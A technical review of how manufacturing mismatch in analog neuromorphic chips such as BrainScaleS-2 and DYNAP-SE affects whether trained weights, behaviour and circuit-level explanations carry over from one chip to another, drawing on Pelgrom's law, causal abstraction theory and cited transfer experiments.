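# Device mismatch and whether interpretations transfer between neuromorphic chips

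## Analog chips, device mismatch and circuit-level explanations

Neuromorphic chips are integrated circuits that compute with electronic counterparts of neurons and synapses. The idea dates from the late 1980s. Indiveri and Liu (2015), in *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems*, identify memory as the main difference from ordinary computers. A conventional processor fetches numbers from a separate store, whereas in a neuromorphic chip, as in a brain, the synapses both hold the stored values and do part of the computing. Some neuromorphic chips are fully digital. Others are analog or, more often, mixed-signal, with analog circuits that reproduce the neurons and synapses and digital circuits that carry settings and spikes, the brief pulses by which neurons communicate.

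Nominally identical analog chips, meaning chips made to the same design and loaded with the same settings, still contain slightly different transistors, so they run slightly different networks. An explanation of how a network on one chip produces its behaviour, including which neurons do what and how they work together, may be false of another chip, or of the same chip a year later. Almost nobody has directly tested how well such explanations carry over, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that measured something else, usually accuracy.

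### Neurons, synapses and weights as physical quantities

A biological neuron accumulates its input as a voltage across the cell membrane and fires when that voltage crosses a threshold. On BrainScaleS-2, a mixed-signal chip from Heidelberg University, a capacitor takes the place of the membrane. Its voltage V obeys

C dV/dt = −g_leak (V − V_leak) + I

where C is the capacitance, I the incoming current, and g_leak the conductance of a leak that pulls the voltage back towards its resting value V_leak. When V reaches the threshold, the circuit sends out a spike and resets. No part of the chip calculates this equation; charge on a leaky capacitor simply behaves that way. Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, mark the difference by saying that analog systems emulate neurons while digital systems simulate them.

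DYNAP-SE, a mixed-signal chip from Zurich, uses currents to represent the same quantities. Its transistors operate below the voltage at which they normally count as switched on, where current depends exponentially on voltage. Indiveri and Liu point out that ion channels in real neurons show a similar exponential dependence, so a few transistors, sometimes one, can replace a much larger digital circuit. The drawback is that a small voltage difference between two transistors becomes a percentage difference between their currents.

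The synapse circuit of DYNAP-SE shows what this can do. To a first approximation, according to Mehta, AlKilany and colleagues (2026), in *Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware*, its output current I_syn follows

τ dI_syn/dt + I_syn = I_w I_g / I_τ, with τ = C_syn U_T / (κ I_τ)

Here I_w is the weight, I_g a gain, and I_τ a current that sets how quickly the response fades. C_syn is a capacitance, U_T a voltage proportional to temperature, and κ a property of the transistors. A single off-target device can change both the timing and the strength of a connection. If I_τ is 10% too small on one synapse, the response fades about 11% more slowly. Because I_τ also divides the right-hand side, a sustained input produces about 11% more current.

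Neuromorphic chips implement weights differently. Each synapse on BrainScaleS-2 stores a 6-bit number, and an analog circuit turns every arriving spike into a current pulse proportional to that number. On DYNAP-SE, all neurons in a core share one weight setting for each type of synapse. Because the analog synapse circuits are noisy and nonlinear, Haag, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks*, strengthened a connection by adding parallel synapses between the same two units. An engineer can copy either chip's settings exactly to another chip, but the resulting currents will differ.

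Digital chips avoid most of the problems caused by device mismatch. They store each weight as bits, so a transistor that is a few per cent off makes no difference as long as every voltage is still read correctly as 0 or 1. Indiveri and Liu note that designers of digital neuromorphic circuits can guarantee bit-for-bit agreement with software, in which case an explanation that is true of one copy of a chip is true of every copy. Some discrepancies remain, however. *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation* (2023), which compares networks across simulators and neuromorphic chips, attributes the discrepancies it finds to differing neuron models, rounding, and the fact that asynchronous chips such as Speck and SpiNNaker2 are not fully deterministic. Neuron models and rounding cause discrepancies between different designs, but hardly any between copies of the same design.

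### The main chips

BrainScaleS-2 has 512 neurons and runs about a thousand times faster than biology. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) gives its synapse count as 131,072. Engineers can adjust each neuron's parameters individually, and converters on the chip digitise many membrane voltages in parallel, which is important for looking inside a network. Several early experiments used a prototype with 32 neurons and 1,024 synapses.

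DYNAP-SE has four cores of 256 neurons, with 64 synapses per neuron, and runs at biological speed. Its spikes are easy to record, but Haag and colleagues describe its internal states as only partly observable.

Memristor and phase-change arrays are grids of memory devices in which the conductance of each device is a weight. A memristor is a resistor whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. A phase-change cell stores its value in a material that is partly glassy and partly crystalline. Applying a voltage to a row sends a current through each device in that row, equal to the voltage times the device's conductance. The currents add up on the column wires, so the grid multiplies a list of inputs by a whole matrix of weights in one step. Cramer and colleagues describe memristors as intrinsically analog and subject to both manufacturing variability and drift, the gradual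 change of a stored value after it is set.

### Mismatch, noise and two remedies

Device mismatch is the variation that manufacturing causes between transistors or memory devices designed to be identical. *Robust neuromorphic coupled oscillators for adaptive pacemakers* (Krause, van Bavel and colleagues, 2021) reports that 256 synapses sharing one setting on one core of a DYNAP-SE chip had time constants of 30 ± 4 ms. If the 4 ms is a standard deviation, the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) is about 0.13. Thirty milliseconds after a spike, a synapse with a time constant of 26 ms retains 32% of its current, while one at 34 ms retains 41%. Mehta and colleagues put the coefficient of variation for the chip more generally at up to 0.2.

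Mismatch appears in a running chip as fixed-pattern noise, the part of the variation between circuits that stays the same from trial to trial. Temporal noise is the variation of a single circuit from one trial to the next. Its sources include thermal noise, crosstalk between wires and the limited stability of stored analog values, according to Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018) in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*. On Spikey, an older Heidelberg chip, temporal noise is large enough that two runs with identical configuration and input generally give different network activity, as Pfeil, Jordan and colleagues (2014) report in *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks*.

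Repeating a test on one chip averages away only the temporal noise. A hundred runs can give a researcher a firm result about that chip, including its fixed pattern, but no information about the next chip, whose pattern is different.

Calibration is the older of the two usual remedies. An engineer measures each circuit and adjusts its control settings until its behaviour approaches a target. On the BrainScaleS-2 prototype, every neuron has 18 adjustable parameters, and calibration reduced deviations in time constants to below 5%. Calibration is more limited on DYNAP-SE, because changing a setting affects every neuron in a core.

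Training can instead compensate for the mismatch. In chip-in-the-loop training, the physical chip computes the responses and software computes the weight changes. Cramer and colleagues ran each batch of inputs on BrainScaleS-2 and recorded the spikes and membrane voltages. They inserted these recordings into a software model that assumed ideal, identical neurons, used the model to calculate the weight changes, and wrote the new weights to the chip before running the next batch. Because the errors came from the real chip, training fitted the weights to that particular chip, compensating for its peculiarities without anyone having measured them.

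### Explanations and interventions

A circuit-level explanation is a claim about which components of a network do what, and how together they produce a behaviour. The standards for such claims come mostly from work on software networks, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and distinguish the study of internal mechanisms from behavioural evaluation, which looks only at what a model does. Recordings alone do not establish a mechanism, because a neuron can be active whenever a behaviour occurs without contributing to it. Researchers therefore need to intervene by setting or changing an internal component and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) accordingly treats a large class of explanations as claims that a component,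 path or circuit causally supports a behaviour of the network.

Activation patching is the standard software version. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs. The researcher runs the network on a normal input and saves all the internal activity, then runs it on an altered input that lacks the relevant signal, and finally repeats one of the runs with a single component's activity swapped in from the other. The component was necessary if corrupting it in an otherwise normal run destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if restoring it in an otherwise corrupted run brings the behaviour back.

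The procedure is harder on an analog chip because repeated runs differ slightly even without the swap, and any effect has to be distinguished from that variation. Researchers also have fewer places to intervene. They can silence a neuron, change a weight or gain, or replace live spikes with recorded ones, but they usually can't overwrite an arbitrary voltage mid-run.

Mehta and colleagues did something close to patching on DYNAP-SE. Their network of 60 neurons with fixed random connections had to tell the spoken word "five" from "nine", while a software controller adjusted two gains on the chip and one in the software readout every 40 ms. Across five such networks, adding the controller and training it together with the readout raised mean accuracy from 71.4% to 88.6%. They then changed only the gains in the trained system. Holding the gains at their average lowered accuracy by 18.8 percentage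 points, and playing back the gains from a different recording lowered it by 14.1. Both results suggest that the trained system relies on gains matched to the current input, although with only five networks neither is significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests. The interventions don't show whether the task itself requires gain control. Retraining the readout without it reached 83.9%, which is most of the same improvement by a rather different mechanism.

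### Four things that may carry over

When someone moves a network to a second chip, it helps to ask separately whether the training recipe, the trained weights, the behaviour and the mechanism transfer.

Wunderlich and colleagues trained the BrainScaleS-2 prototype to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. They tuned the learning rule's settings separately on three chips and tried each set of settings on every chip. The network learned the game in all nine cases. This is encouraging for engineers who want to reuse a learning rule and its settings on different chips, but it is little evidence about whether explanations transfer, because each chip learned its own weights.

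Learned weights are easy to copy to another chip, but it is an open question whether they still work there. In the Pong experiment, the weights had adapted to the individual neurons. For connections that led to unrewarded moves, the learned weight correlated at 0.76 with the weight at which the receiving neuron began to fire. This adaptation also produced visible stripes in the table of learned weights. Someone reading that table as an explanation might mistake a stripe of strong weights for a preference for one paddle position, when it only compensated for a neuron that was hard to excite. When Wunderlich and colleagues shuffled which physical neuron filled which role in the network, on the same chip and with the weights unchanged, the mean reward fell by about half.

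Most experiments measure behaviour. Cramer and colleagues reached 97.6% accuracy on a handwritten-digit task with BrainScaleS-2 and 98.0% with the same network in software. These close results show that both networks solve the task, but the work could be divided quite differently among the neurons in each.

The mechanism carries over to the other chip only if the same explanation passes the same interventions there, with each part matched to the same role. From here on, "transfer of an explanation" means passing this test.

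Two chips can produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms, as an invented example based on a real circuit shows. Krause and colleagues built an oscillator on DYNAP-SE from 16 excitatory and 4 inhibitory neurons. A constant input current charges the excitatory group, which activates the inhibitory group, which shuts the excitatory group down, and the cycle restarts. The input current and the strength of the connection from the excitatory to the inhibitory group set the pace. In the invented example, a cycle on chip A lasts 500 ms: 400 ms for charging, 60 ms for activating the inhibitory group and 40 ms for the shutdown. An engineer loads the network onto chip B, finds the rhythm slightly off, and adjusts the current and the connection strength until a cycle there also takes 500 ms. Because the transistors differ, the same three stages on chip B now take 250, 210 and 40 ms.

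The two chips look equivalent when judged by output timing alone. A researcher who had studied chip A would conclude that the input current determines how long each cycle takes and that the connection to the inhibitory group barely matters. To test this, the researcher strengthens the connection on both chips enough to halve the time it takes to activate the inhibitory group. The cycle shortens by 6% on chip A, much as the explanation predicts, but by 21% on chip B, where the explanation fails. Tuning a chip to match an output makes this kind of divergence more likely, because the engineer stops as soon as the output is right.

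Differences in wiring can also be mistaken for differences in mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models and found that circuits with visibly different wiring carried out the same computation and could largely replace one another. Their models were software, free of hardware noise, but the caution applies at least as much to chips, where different weights may only compensate for different neurons, as in the Pong network. Comparing wiring diagrams will therefore not settle whether a mechanism has carried over, though running the same interventions on both chips might.

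### Neurons, populations and algorithms

Whether the explanation of the oscillator failed on chip B depends partly on how detailed it was. Both chips run the cycle of charging, activation and shutdown, but the claim about which control most affects the pace does not hold on chip B.

The most detailed explanations concern single neurons, for instance that a particular neuron in the excitatory group always fires first and sets off the rest. These seem the least likely to transfer between chips, because which neuron fires first depends on which is most excitable, and that is due to random variation in manufacturing.

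A population-level explanation treats a group of neurons as one unit whose combined activity represents one variable. Krause and colleagues counted the excitatory group as active when its pooled activity passed 50%, regardless of which neurons contributed. Haag and colleagues used ten neurons for each unit of their network to make it less sensitive to noise and to differences between neurons. Explanations at this level are more likely to transfer to a second chip if the groups are large enough and mismatch does not push a whole group in the same direction.

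The most abstract explanations describe only the algorithm, meaning the variables and the operations on them, regardless of the hardware that implements them. Engineers sometimes calibrate chips so that the same algorithm describes each one. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) describes a navigation network on BrainScaleS-2 in which certain neurons should fire at a rate proportional to r_exc (1 − r_inh), the excitatory input rate scaled down by the inhibitory one. Calibration adjusts the neurons on each chip until they do. The algorithm then holds on every calibrated chip, at least near the middle of the firing range, where the match matters most, although the settings differ from chip to chip. Because such an explanation omits hardware detail, it offers little help in predicting what happens when a particular neuron fails.

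Pfeil and colleagues tested a population-level explanation on Spikey, a neuromorphic chip with device mismatch. The explanation was that neurons which inhibit one another keep their activity from becoming correlated, even when they share inputs. They recorded the spikes of a network of 192 inhibitory neurons, then fed the same number of spikes back into the neurons with the timing scrambled, which removed the feedback but kept the shared input. The comparison supported the explanation. They averaged over 100 random networks, each of which used different physical synapses and therefore had a different pattern of mismatch. The result therefore does not depend on a single placement, though the average could hide individual networks in which the mechanism was weak. Greater differences between the neurons weakened the feedback, in some cases enough for overall correlations to rise.

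## What theory predicts for an explanation moved to another chip

The difference between two copies of a circuit depends first on the size of their transistors. A transistor starts to conduct strongly when the voltage on its gate, the terminal that controls it, passes a threshold. The threshold depends on dopants, impurity atoms that manufacturers implant in the silicon and that land at random. Pelgrom and colleagues (1998), in *Transistor matching in analog CMOS applications*, name random variation in the number of active dopants beneath the gate as the most important source of threshold mismatch.

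### From dopant atoms to currents

Pelgrom's law, which dates from 1989, relates this mismatch to the area of the gate:

σ(ΔV_th) = A / √(W L)

Here ΔV_th is the difference in threshold voltage between two neighbouring transistors designed to be identical, and σ is its standard deviation. W and L are the gate's width and length, and A is a constant of the manufacturing process. The square root comes from random variation in the number of dopant atoms under the gate. A gate with four times the area covers about four times as many dopants, but their number fluctuates only about twice as much, so the relative fluctuation halves.

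The law is an approximation. IEEE's *Transistor Mismatch*, an engineering overview, notes that transistors depart from it in manufacturing processes below 65 nm, where ragged gate edges and other irregularities add variation. *Exploiting Inherent Error-Resiliency of Neuromorphic Computing to achieve Extreme Energy-Efficiency* (2018) also includes a mismatch term that grows with the distance between the two transistors.

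For transistors that run below threshold, as on DYNAP-SE, *A Mixed-Signal Structured AdEx Neuron for Accelerated Neuromorphic Cores* (2018) gives the current as

I = I_0 exp((V_g − V_th) / (n U_T))

where V_g is the gate voltage, I_0 a constant of the transistor, and U_T about 26 mV at room temperature. The slope factor κ is 1/n, and 0.7 is a typical value. If two transistors receive the same gate voltage but one has a threshold 5 mV lower, their currents differ by a factor of exp(0.7 × 5 / 26), which is 1.14. The transistor with the lower threshold passes about 14% more current.

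Above threshold, the same 5 mV changes the current less, because current there grows only as a power of the gate voltage. In an example from IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2015), the change is 5%. In *Neuromorphic electronic circuits for building autonomous cognitive systems*, Chicca, Stefanini and colleagues (2014) accept that mismatch is more prominent below threshold but consider it a critical problem for any analog neural network.

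Making transistors bigger reduces mismatch but uses much more chip area. If the thresholds of neighbouring transistors typically differ by 5 mV, reducing the typical difference in current to 1% would require gates about 180 times as large.

### Differences of degree and differences of kind

The same threshold mismatch can barely affect one property of a neuron and greatly change another. Leo, Gibertini and colleagues (2025), in *An Asynchronous Mixed-Signal Resonate-and-Fire Neuron*, measured one neuron circuit on 100 dies, the pieces of silicon that each become a chip. The neuron responds selectively to inputs at its resonant frequency. Across the dies, the coefficient of variation was 2% for its resting voltages, 15% for its resonant frequency (mean 170 Hz), and 68% for its Q-factor, which describes how slowly an oscillation dies away and therefore how selective the neuron is.

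Suppose a researcher studies one of these dies and explains the neuron as a detector for 170 Hz. If the frequencies follow a bell curve, about a third of the other dies will resonate more than 25 Hz away from that. An engineer can retune them by adjusting a bias current, one of the control currents that set a circuit's operating point. The vaguer claim that the neuron picks out some narrow band of frequencies would hold for more dies, though the band will be much wider on some than on others because their Q-factors vary.

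Mismatch can also change the type of firing a neuron can produce. In *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems*, Mendolia, Wen and colleagues (2025) designed a neuron that can fire either single spikes at regular intervals or bursts. Its firing pattern depends on two feedback loops, one fast and one slow, each with its own tipping point. If the slow loop tips at a lower input than the fast one, the neuron can burst. Otherwise it can only spike regularly. Mismatch moves both tipping points and can reverse their order.

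Mendolia and colleagues simulated 200 randomly mismatched copies of the circuit for each mode, with bias currents in the picoampere range. Only 75 to 80% of the copies fired steadily. With settings meant for regular spiking, a few copies burst instead, and firing frequency had a coefficient of variation of 36%. With settings meant for bursting, only about half burst. Raising all the bias currents a thousandfold made every copy fire and cut the variation in spiking frequency to 11%, but 23% of the copies meant to burst still spiked regularly instead.

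These percentages come entirely from simulations of a revised design with larger transistors, which the team had not yet manufactured. The team did build an earlier version with 16 neurons on a chip. All 16 could produce similar behaviour, but each needed its own bias settings. The measurements therefore confirm that identical settings don't give identical neurons in this circuit, but the rate at which neurons switch from one kind of behaviour to another remains a prediction.

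### A neuron that needs both inputs

A small calculation shows how a spread in parameters can make an explanation false. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each with weight 0.7, and a firing threshold of 1 (the neuron's threshold, not a transistor's). One active input contributes 0.7, which is too little to make the neuron fire, while two contribute 1.4, which is enough. The explanation is that the neuron fires only if both inputs are active.

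If many chips contain this neuron and mismatch gives each parameter an independent 20% spread, the upper end of the range for DYNAP-SE, then the weights w₁ and w₂ each have a standard deviation of 0.14 and the threshold θ has one of 0.2. *Mapping High-Performance RNNs to In-Memory Neuromorphic Chips* (Nair and Indiveri, 2019) models mismatch the same way, multiplying each parameter by 1 plus a normally distributed random error.

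The neuron never fires if w₁ + w₂ is less than θ. The difference w₁ + w₂ − θ averages 0.4, with a standard deviation of √(0.14² + 0.14² + 0.2²) = 0.28. Zero is 1.42 standard deviations below the average, so the neuron never fires on about 8% of chips. The neuron fires on the first input alone if w₁ exceeds θ. The difference w₁ − θ averages −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the first input alone is enough on about 11% of chips. The probability is the same for the second input.

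Some chips fail on both single inputs, because an unusually low threshold makes both failures more likely. Allowing for that overlap, the explanation is false in at least one way on about a quarter of the chips. Replacing the bell curve with a skewed distribution, which suits currents that depend exponentially on voltage, changes the figures only slightly, from 8% and 11% to about 8% and 10%.

| Variation between chips | Never fires | Fires on a given single input |
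|---|---|---|
| Independent 20% spread | 8% | 11% |
| Independent 10% spread | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Independent 20% spread, each parameter averaged over ten copies | 0.0004% | 0.005% |
| 20% spread shared by both weights, nothing else varies | 8% | 2% |

Under Pelgrom's law, halving the spread requires transistors with four times the area. This reduces failures by far more than half. Averaging each parameter over ten independent copies divides its spread by √10 and brings both failure rates below 0.01%. Making a transistor's gate area ten times larger also divides its mismatch by √10, because the transistor then averages over ten times as many dopants.

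A population of ten separate neurons does somewhat worse than ten averaged copies of each parameter, because each neuron applies its own threshold before the group pools its activity. If the group counts as active when at least half its neurons fire, it responds wrongly to a given single input on about 0.25% of chips, compared with 11% for a single neuron. This lower error rate is the theoretical case for population-level explanations.

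An explanation that covers more neurons is also less likely to be entirely correct on another chip. Without any averaging, an explanation that assigns this role to ten separate neurons is entirely correct on only about 6% of chips. Even with every parameter averaged over ten copies, an explanation that covers a thousand such neurons has at least one error on roughly one chip in ten. Whether one error matters depends on the rest of the network.

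Averaging reduces only independent errors. In the last row of the table, both weights on a chip are too strong or too weak by the same factor, so adding more copies with that error does not reduce it. One cause of such shared errors is process variation, which IEEE's overview distinguishes from mismatch between neighbouring transistors because it shifts every device on a wafer in the same direction. Local mismatch can also cause a shared error if it affects a circuit that supplies many others. Greatorex and colleagues (2024), in *TEXEL*, found a visible difference in neuron response between the cores of one chip and attributed it to mismatch in the biasing circuitry.

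A shared shift is harmless if it multiplies the weights and the threshold by the same factor, because whether the neuron fires depends only on the size of the weights relative to the threshold. It is also easier to correct, although each chip has to be tuned separately. *Liquid State Machine with Dendritically Enhanced Readout for Low-power, Neuromorphic VLSI Implementations* (2014) leaves such variation out of its mismatch simulations on the grounds that tuning the bias settings can remove it.

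### Transfer as causal abstraction

In the two-input example it is obvious whether the explanation is true. For larger networks, the theory of causal abstraction defines when an explanation is true. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start from two models, a detailed one that contains every neuron and weight and a simple one that represents the explanation. An alignment connects them by assigning a group of detailed components to each variable of the simple model, with no component in two groups, and giving a rule for translating each group's state into a value of its variable. It ignores the remaining components.

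The test compares two routes to the same result. A researcher intervenes on the detailed model, waits for it to settle, and translates the outcome into the terms of the simple model. The researcher then carries out the corresponding intervention directly on the simple model. The explanation is exactly right if the two agree for every intervention i in the chosen set:

τ(L_i) = H_ω(i)

L_i is the detailed model after intervention i, and H_ω(i) is the simple model after the corresponding intervention, ω(i). The function τ translates states, and ω translates interventions.

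The equation is first established with chip A as L. The explanation transfers exactly to chip B if the equation still holds when chip B replaces chip A and H, τ, ω and the set of interventions stay the same.

No analog chip will pass an exact test, so the practical version allows a bounded error. Let d be a measure of distance between two states of the simple model. The error on chip B is

E_B = max over i of d(τ(B_i), H_ω(i))

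and the explanation transfers with tolerance ε if E_B is at most ε. Geiger and colleagues credit the use of a maximum to earlier work by Beckers and others. Their own definition is more general: the researcher chooses how often each intervention occurs and which statistic, such as the average, summarises the results.

Whether an explanation passes can depend on the choice between average and maximum error. Two inputs can be on or off in four combinations, and a neuron that wrongly fires when only the first is on still gives the right answer for the other three. Its average score is 75%, or over 99% if the first input rarely occurs alone, but its maximum error is as large as it can be. The average suits a user who wants to know how often the explanation will mislead, while the maximum is better for someone who wants to rely on it in every case the test covers.

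Setting the inputs tests only behaviour, so the interventions must also change activity inside the network. Suppose a neuron P on chip A signals to the rest of the network that both inputs are active. On chip B, P is one of the 8% that never fire, and a neighbour, Q, has been trained to carry that signal instead. The two chips respond identically to every input, but forcing P to fire changes the output only on chip A, so the explanation fails to transfer. A researcher who was free to choose a new alignment could match Q on chip B to P on chip A, and the explanation would then pass the test. That would show that both chips run the same algorithm, but the researcher could not have located it on chip B from the work on chip A alone.

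The rule that translates firing rates into values raises a similar problem. If P fires 80 times a second on chip A when both inputs are active, a researcher might count anything above 40 as "on". A weaker P on chip B that reaches only 35 would not count as on, although it plays the same role. It seems reasonable to let researchers re-measure each neuron's range on the new chip, provided they settle the procedure in advance, because with unlimited freedom to adjust the translation they could make almost any chip fit the explanation.

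Geiger and colleagues developed the theory for software. Their models are deterministic, and they stress that researchers can measure and set a deep learning model's internal variables with perfect precision. Analog chips meet neither condition. Researchers also have to decide whether the same intervention on two chips means writing the same stored weight or producing the same current. An explanation could pass the test under one definition and fail under the other.

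The theory also guarantees transfer when an exact transformation turns chip A's detailed model into chip B's. Exact transformations can be chained, so any explanation that holds on B then also holds on A, in translated terms. Mendolia and colleagues give an example in their neuron, where multiplying every bias current by the same factor, within the subthreshold range, speeds up the circuit but keeps its feedback loops in proportion. An explanation of which loop ends a burst still holds at the new speed, though any burst duration it gives in milliseconds must be rescaled. Ordinary mismatch changes each current by a different factor, so it does not generally keep the loops in proportion.

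For approximate transfer, if d behaves like an ordinary distance, then E_B is at most E_A + D, where D is the largest difference between the two chips under the same interventions, after translation. So an explanation that is nearly right on chip A is also nearly right on any chip that responds almost identically.

D can be large even when the mismatch is modest. Nair and Indiveri simulated four-layer recurrent networks with random weights. They compared each unit's activity in a mismatched spiking network with its activity in the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than a flat line. With 51 units per layer and 20% mismatch, the average score was 0.9 in the first layer, 0.5 in the second, −1.5 in the third and −3.7 in the fourth. Without mismatch, it stayed at 0.9 or above. Using 500 units per layer did not help, as the average was already −1.0 in the second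 layer.

Random networks without a task are a severe test because they haven't been trained to keep errors small. The scores are also for individual units, and a population average could match much better. Still, the scores suggest that explanations of single neurons should become less reliable in deeper layers, even when the chips' first layers look almost the same.

### Mortal computation

The most pessimistic argument about moving anything between analog chips is Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation, introduced in 2022. Hinton considered hardware whose connections and nonlinearities vary in unknown ways from copy to copy, and a learning procedure that makes use of those variations. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes his conclusion that the learned parameters "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". The computation is mortal because it is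 lost when the hardware fails, whereas the weights on a digital computer can run on any copy of the machine.

Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, develop the idea into a general programme for computing in which software and hardware are inseparable. They mainly hope to save energy. Fetching data from a separate memory chip takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on it, and a network that computes where it stores its weights avoids that transfer. The drawback they describe is that a system's knowledge, behaviour and "quirks" disappear when its hardware fails.

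The same explanation can be true of two chips even when their weights are mortal in Hinton's sense, so that weights learned on chip A are useless on chip B. The two-input neuron is an example. Suppose the synapses on chip A multiply every stored weight by 1.5 and those on chip B multiply it by 0.8. Each chip learns to fire only when both inputs are active, so chip A stores weights of about 0.47 and chip B stores weights of about 0.88. The effective weight is 0.7 on both chips, so the same explanation applies to both. If the stored weights were swapped, chip A would fire on a single input and chip B would never fire.

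The reverse can happen too. An output might fire when either of two neurons, P or Q, fires. With one set of weights, P fires on chip A while Q stays just below its threshold. On chip B, the same weights make Q fire and leave P just below its threshold. Judged by the output, the weights have transferred, but the explanation that P carries the signal is false on chip B.

Whether the weights transfer is therefore a poor guide to whether the explanation does, because that depends on which facts the explanation relies on. "The stored weight is 0.47 because this synapse amplifies by 1.5" applies to only one chip, while "Neither input can reach the threshold alone" applies to any chip where the inequality holds, regardless of how the chip satisfies it. Brains are also mortal in Hinton's sense, yet neuroscientists describe circuits that are common to a whole species.

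Hinton's argument gives a reason to worry that some explanations won't transfer. A learning procedure that optimizes performance on a single chip will use whatever helps, including an accidental property that no other copy of the chip shares. An explanation of the resulting solution has to mention that property, so it will fail on other chips for the same reason the weights do. How often training produces such solutions is an empirical question.

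Kleiner distinguishes two readings of mortal computation. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary one that an outside programmer doesn't fully know, so its mortality is partly a matter of ignorance. An engineer who measured the two amplification factors in the example could convert chip A's weights for chip B by multiplying them by 1.5/0.8. On the second reading, a mortal computation goes beyond what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, could carry out, so a digital model of the chip might miss part of the mechanism.

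The second reading looks unlikely for a working chip. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that idealised analog machines with infinitely precise values can in principle solve problems that no Turing machine can, but lose this advantage once the computation has to withstand arbitrarily small perturbations. Neuromorphic chips have to work despite temporal noise, so they don't have this advantage. A digital description of such a chip must therefore exist in principle, though it may not be short or fit a second chip.

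Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, propose training a large network and then building its parameters permanently into an analog device, such as a block of nanostructured glass, rather than letting each chip learn for itself. They suggest that a programmable part could compensate for differences between the trained model and the manufactured one. Every copy would then start from the same weights and the same candidate explanation. But adjusting the programmable part until the outputs match could hide a change in mechanism, as in the retuned oscillator example.

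## Experiments that move trained networks between chips and neurons

Ulmann and colleagues share Hinton's view of copied weights and conclude that engineers must train, or at least fine-tune, an analog network on the system that will run it. Most experiments support this, but a few designs have run the same weights on several chips with almost no loss. Comparing the failures with the successes gives some idea of when an explanation might also transfer.

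### Copied weights on three chips

In *On the Sensitivity of Analog Artificial Neural Network Models to Process Variation*, Afroz, Sayem and colleagues (2024) moved small classifiers between three chips they picked at random from 40 copies of one design. The chips store weights as charge on floating gates, the insulated gates also used in flash memory. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and, instead of spiking, gives an output that rises along an S-shaped curve from a lower to an upper limit.

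Each dataset consisted of 1,000 points in a plane, split evenly between two classes, and the network had to classify each point from its two coordinates. The network had one output neuron and a hidden layer of two, four or six neurons, depending on the dataset. Such a network has a simple circuit-level explanation, in which each hidden neuron divides the plane along a line and the output neuron combines these divisions into a boundary between the classes.

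In software, the trained networks classified more than 95% of the points correctly. With the same weights, the three chips averaged 50% across the three datasets, no better than guessing. Training on one chip and copying the weights to another did little better, reducing accuracy by 30 to 50 percentage points. In one example, two chips from the same wafer produced clearly different decision boundaries from the same weights, and accuracy fell from over 95% on the first to 50% on the second.

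These scores don't measure how much of the mechanism broke. On the first dataset, all three chips scored 49 or 50% with the software weights. A network that puts every point in the same class scores 50%, and a large error in a single output neuron could make it do that even if every hidden neuron still drew the right line. One chip scored 31% on the third dataset, so reversing all its answers would have given 69%. That network still separated the classes to some extent, but with the labels swapped.

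Afroz and colleagues then tried to make the chips more alike before copying the weights. The S-shaped curves of two nominally identical neurons can differ in height, steepness, and horizontal or vertical position. The chips have controls for height and steepness but none for position or for the synapses. The team adjusted height and steepness, then searched the second chip for neurons whose curves were positioned similarly to those on the first. With copied weights, accuracy then averaged about 75%, roughly halfway between guessing and the team's target of 95%.

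Searching for similar neurons changes which physical neuron fills each role. This does not necessarily count against an explanation transferring, because the team matched neurons by their individual response curves, not by how the network used them.

### Retraining neuron by neuron

The second chip needed further training to reach 95%. Afroz and colleagues counted iterations, each of which presents the whole dataset to the chip and then updates the weights. Chip 2 needed almost 1,900 iterations for each dataset when it started from random weights, and fewer when it started from weights that another chip had already learned.

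They first recorded the output of every neuron on the source chip for every point. On the target chip, they trained one neuron at a time, from the input side to the output, until each neuron's output matched its counterpart's recorded output closely enough. Then they trained all the weights together until the network reached 95%. The last column of the table gives the total for this procedure when chip 3 was the source.

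| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Accuracy with software weights on chips 1, 2 and 3 | Iterations on chip 2 from random weights | Iterations on chip 2 from chip 3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 50%, 49%, 49% | 1,873 | 400 |
| Second | 4 | 59%, 60%, 61% | 1,882 | 1,004 |
| Third | 6 | 45%, 46%, 31% | 1,840 | 276 |

When the team also matched the neurons beforehand, training on the first dataset took 36 iterations instead of 1,873. The savings quoted here are probably somewhat high, because training time varies by chance and chip 2 was the slowest of the three chips on that dataset (from random weights, chip 1 needed 970 iterations and chip 3 needed 630). Starting from another chip's weights was still faster in every case the team tried.

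Neuron-by-neuron training tries to reproduce each neuron's role directly. If a hidden neuron on chip 3 responds to points above a certain line, its counterpart on chip 2 learns to respond to the same points, whatever weights that takes. If every neuron matched perfectly, an explanation of which neuron responds to which points would hold on both chips. Silencing a hidden neuron should then have a similar effect on both, but this is less certain. The records cover only ordinary inputs, and the output neuron might react differently on each chip to combinations of hidden-neuron activity that never occurred in them.

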